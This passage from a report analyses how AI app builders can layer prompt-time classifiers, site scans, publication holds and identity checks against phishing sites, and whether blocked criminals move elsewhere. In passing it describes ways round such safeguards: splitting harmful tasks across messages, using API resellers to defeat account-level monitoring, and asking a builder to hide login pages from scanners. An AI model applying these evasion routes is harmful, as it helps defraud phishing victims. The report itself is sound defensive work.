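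Tests of other safeguards show a similar pattern. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a study of seven defences against jailbreaks. In all 15 pairs that the researchers could compare, the two defences tended to miss the same attacks, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 (zero would mean no association). Almost all of these associations disappeared when the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty. If the prompt-time check and the scan were correlated to the same degree, 19–29% of malicious projects would get past both at the miss rates above. At 29%, the scan would add almost nothing, since the prompt-time check alone misses 30%.

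An app builder's checks may overlap less than those seven defences, which all protected one model from single messages. A scan can use evidence that wasn't in any message. For example, splitting a harmful task across several messages may defeat the prompt-time check without affecting the scan.

Much of that advantage disappears if both checks look for the same clues. For example, if both rely on a list of famous brands, a site imitating a small credit union may pass both.

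Using the same AI model for both checks can also make their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Upgrading both checks to the best available models would probably reduce the errors of each, but having two checks might then help less than the operator expected.

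*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models write, defend and test software, they can all miss the same flaws, and it cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models like itself. The paper is about security flaws, but a classifier might similarly fail to flag a phishing page written by a related model.

Lovable may have reduced this risk by using an outside company, Guardio, for one of its checks. But their announcement doesn't say how often Guardio catches sites that Lovable's own checks miss, so the benefit is unknown.

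### How one check can improve the other

Two checks also interrupt more honest users than one. If each wrongly flags 1% of legitimate projects and the errors are independent, together they will flag almost 2%. If the operator acted only when both checks agreed, it would wrongly act against 0.01% of legitimate projects but miss 58% of malicious ones. Operators usually do better to use what one check finds to improve the other.

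When staff confirm that a site is malicious and remove it, the operator can add the conversation that produced it to the prompt classifier's training data. These conversations contain real requests from criminals, whereas AI models wrote many of the examples in published research. The conversations also include steps that look harmless on their own. The retrained classifier may stop similar projects before anyone can visit them.

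To do this, the operator has to keep honest users' conversations too, because it doesn't know in advance which sites it will remove. The classifier also improves slowly, since staff need to confirm enough cases before retraining it. A wrongful takedown could train the classifier to refuse legitimate work. A site that both checks miss becomes a training example only if an outsider reports it.

Glitch, a service where people could make and host small web apps, did something similar before AI app builders existed. Around the end of 2021, Glitch said it had begun to connect outside researchers' findings to its tools for preventing or suspending malicious projects. Its systems and partners flagged fewer than 0.3% of 50,000 projects created that November. Cloudflare also uses patterns from abuse reports, such as common phishing phrases, to improve its email and application security. Neither example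 involves a classifier that reads requests to an AI app builder.

When a conversation is suspicious but too ambiguous to refuse, the app builder can scan the resulting site first. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 projects are malicious, and that the 5,000 most suspicious conversations include 300 of them. If a scan catches 60% of malicious sites and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, 23% of the sites it flags across all projects would be malicious. Among the suspicious 5,000, that share would be 79%. Staff could review those flags first and spend much less time on legitimate sites.

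The real improvement would probably be smaller, because honest projects with suspicious conversations may also have suspicious pages. The delay to users is slight if the scan runs in the background, but the operator has to attach a suspicion score to each project, including honest ones. Lovable runs both kinds of check, but Andriushchenko doesn't mention linking them in his 2025 account of its safeguards.

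An operator can keep a new user's site private until the operator has finished its checks or the user has provided more evidence. If the scan catches a malicious page during that time, the page will not have harmed anyone.

10Web, which builds and hosts WordPress sites, put every site on its 14-day free trial behind a password. According to 10Web's undated announcement, *What's New*, staff had spent months dealing with phishing sites by hand, sometimes after 3 a.m. alerts from Google. Trial users could view their own sites and share a login with clients, but could make a site public for only 15 minutes in every 24 hours. If a phishing campaign's victims arrived evenly over 21 hours, one 15-minute window would expose about 1% of them. The drawbacks are that honest users have to pay to keep a site public and that criminals can get around the limit by paying with a stolen card.

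Other companies verify new users instead. GitLab's *Identity verification* says the code-hosting service asks medium-risk users for a phone number and high-risk users for a credit card. It rejects phone numbers that belong to banned users, which makes it harder for them to return. The web host Bluehost phones new customers before it unlocks their accounts. Some calls reach people who never bought hosting, so the company can discover stolen payment details and reverse the charge. Replit screens people even earlier, at sign-up. *Stopping fraudsters at signup*, a customer story from Stytch, which supplies the screening, says that free hosting like Replit's attracts phishing and cryptocurrency mining.

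These checks collect more personal data and can lock out honest people. On a support forum for the website builder Weebly, mothergoose (2019) wrote in *How do I verify my account?* that the service wouldn't accept an Indian mobile number. The user had been on Weebly for years and urgently needed to publish a site. GitLab warns that phone verification has limited or no support in some countries.

A hold based only on an account's age is easy to avoid. Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, a July 2026 study of the illicit trade in AI accounts, notes that some attackers create fake accounts and let them age so they look legitimate. The operator could instead hold each account's first publication, however old the account is, but a criminal could avoid this by publishing something harmless first.

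### Where blocked users go

People who can't build a phishing site on one service may move to another, which is known as displacement. Techzine's article on the abuse of v0 concluded that "the genie is out of the bottle" because open-source tools and AI models are now good enough to make credible sites. If so, refusing requests might achieve little.

Criminals have alternatives to AI app builders. Sicuranext's *Operation Fashion Weak* (2026) describes a kit for making fake online shops, with PHP code written by DeepSeek. The security company traced the kit from one phishing email to one server. Criminals used the kit to build more than a thousand sites imitating 71 brands, and the sites on that server stole almost 10,000 sets of card details.

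The process was largely automatic. The operators copied a template, changed its settings and web address, and obtained a certificate, which took less than 15 minutes for the fastest sites. Once the AI had written the code, the operators could reuse it hundreds of times, so refusing later requests for individual shops would have done little to stop them. They could also set the kit up again on another server.

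Open models and resold access have become common in other kinds of cybercrime. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) covers a November report in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said that older open models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and that attackers can start a new session and try again if an attempt fails. The report is about computer network break-ins, so it shows that criminals can get capable AI, but not how many use it for phishing sites.

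Resellers offer access to commercial models at discounts of 70–90%. One service that Okta examined, Poison Claude, had 881 users and ran their requests on free credits from a pool of accounts. Reselling doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model, but it can defeat monitoring that tracks accounts, because the model's developer may see one customer's requests spread across several accounts and mixed with other customers' requests. Buyers also take risks, since the reseller can read their prompts, substitute a weaker model or lose its accounts without warning.

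None of this shows what people do after a refusal. Sicuranext, for example, reports no sign that the shop-fraud group had first tried an AI app builder. The effect of displacement depends on both how many people move and how much harm they do afterwards. If a share s of blocked users move, and their new campaigns do r times as much harm as the old ones would have done, the share of harm prevented is:

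1 − s × r

If everyone moves to an equally useful builder with no checks, s and r are both 1 and the refusals prevent no harm. If 80% move but do half as much harm, the refusals prevent 60% of the harm.

The best reply to Techzine's argument is that r may be well below 1, because AI app builders combine fast, cheap generation with trusted hosting. Bordjiba and De la Hoz note that criminals sometimes keep every part of a phishing site on one trusted platform, which makes the site look more legitimate and helps it avoid detection.

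Most alternatives replace only part of that package. The uncensored models that Ji and colleagues tested rarely refused but wrote poor code. A reseller can provide a better model, and a kit supplies working pages, but users of either still need hosting. Criminals who set up their own domains are easier for outsiders to find, and Saha Roy and colleagues found that hosts removed self-hosted phishing pages much more often than pages on free builders.

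Even the shop-fraud group relied partly on mainstream services. When Sicuranext checked 569 of the group's addresses on 13 October 2026, e-commerce platforms had suspended 89 of them, but 211 others still showed a shop.

To take away both advantages, a builder has to scan published sites as well as refuse harmful requests. A user who is refused can write the page with another tool and still look for a trusted host. For instance, some of the phishing pages on Hugging Face were not made with DeepSite. Similarly, after Glitch concentrated on malicious apps, criminals on its service increasingly used simple web pages and PDFs that sent stolen passwords to other companies' servers.

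Techzine's argument is therefore strongest for organised groups that have their own kits and servers, and weaker for beginners, who need a builder for both the page and the hosting. Operators' counts of blocked projects don't separate beginners from organised groups, so the overall effect of refusals is uncertain.

### Which check suits which case

The operator should use a prompt-time check to refuse requests that openly state a harmful intent or clearly reveal one, such as the DeepSite users' instructions to hide a login page from scanners. The operator should also scan anything the account publishes later, because the user may try again with more innocent wording.

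AI app builders can best judge brand imitation from the finished page at publication, since a request rarely shows whether the user has permission to use the brand. Holding the page until the user proves permission would spare an honest design agency a wrongful takedown.

Neither check works well on forwarding pages. Trend Micro recommends tools that can analyse a whole chain of redirects. The host should also rescan these pages, because the destination site can change while the forwarding page stays the same.

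To stop abuse through exported code, the operator has to act before the user downloads it. The operator could extend the hold on new accounts to downloads, but this would delay developers who want to work on their code elsewhere.

**Harms that a takedown can't undo.** Nobody can recall private images or personal records once visitors have copied them, whereas a bank can cancel a stolen card. Cryptocurrency payments are also usually impossible to reverse. Where the harm can't be undone, the operator should refuse clearly harmful requests and hold doubtful projects for review before publication, even if this means more false positives, because an hour online may be enough to cause the harm.
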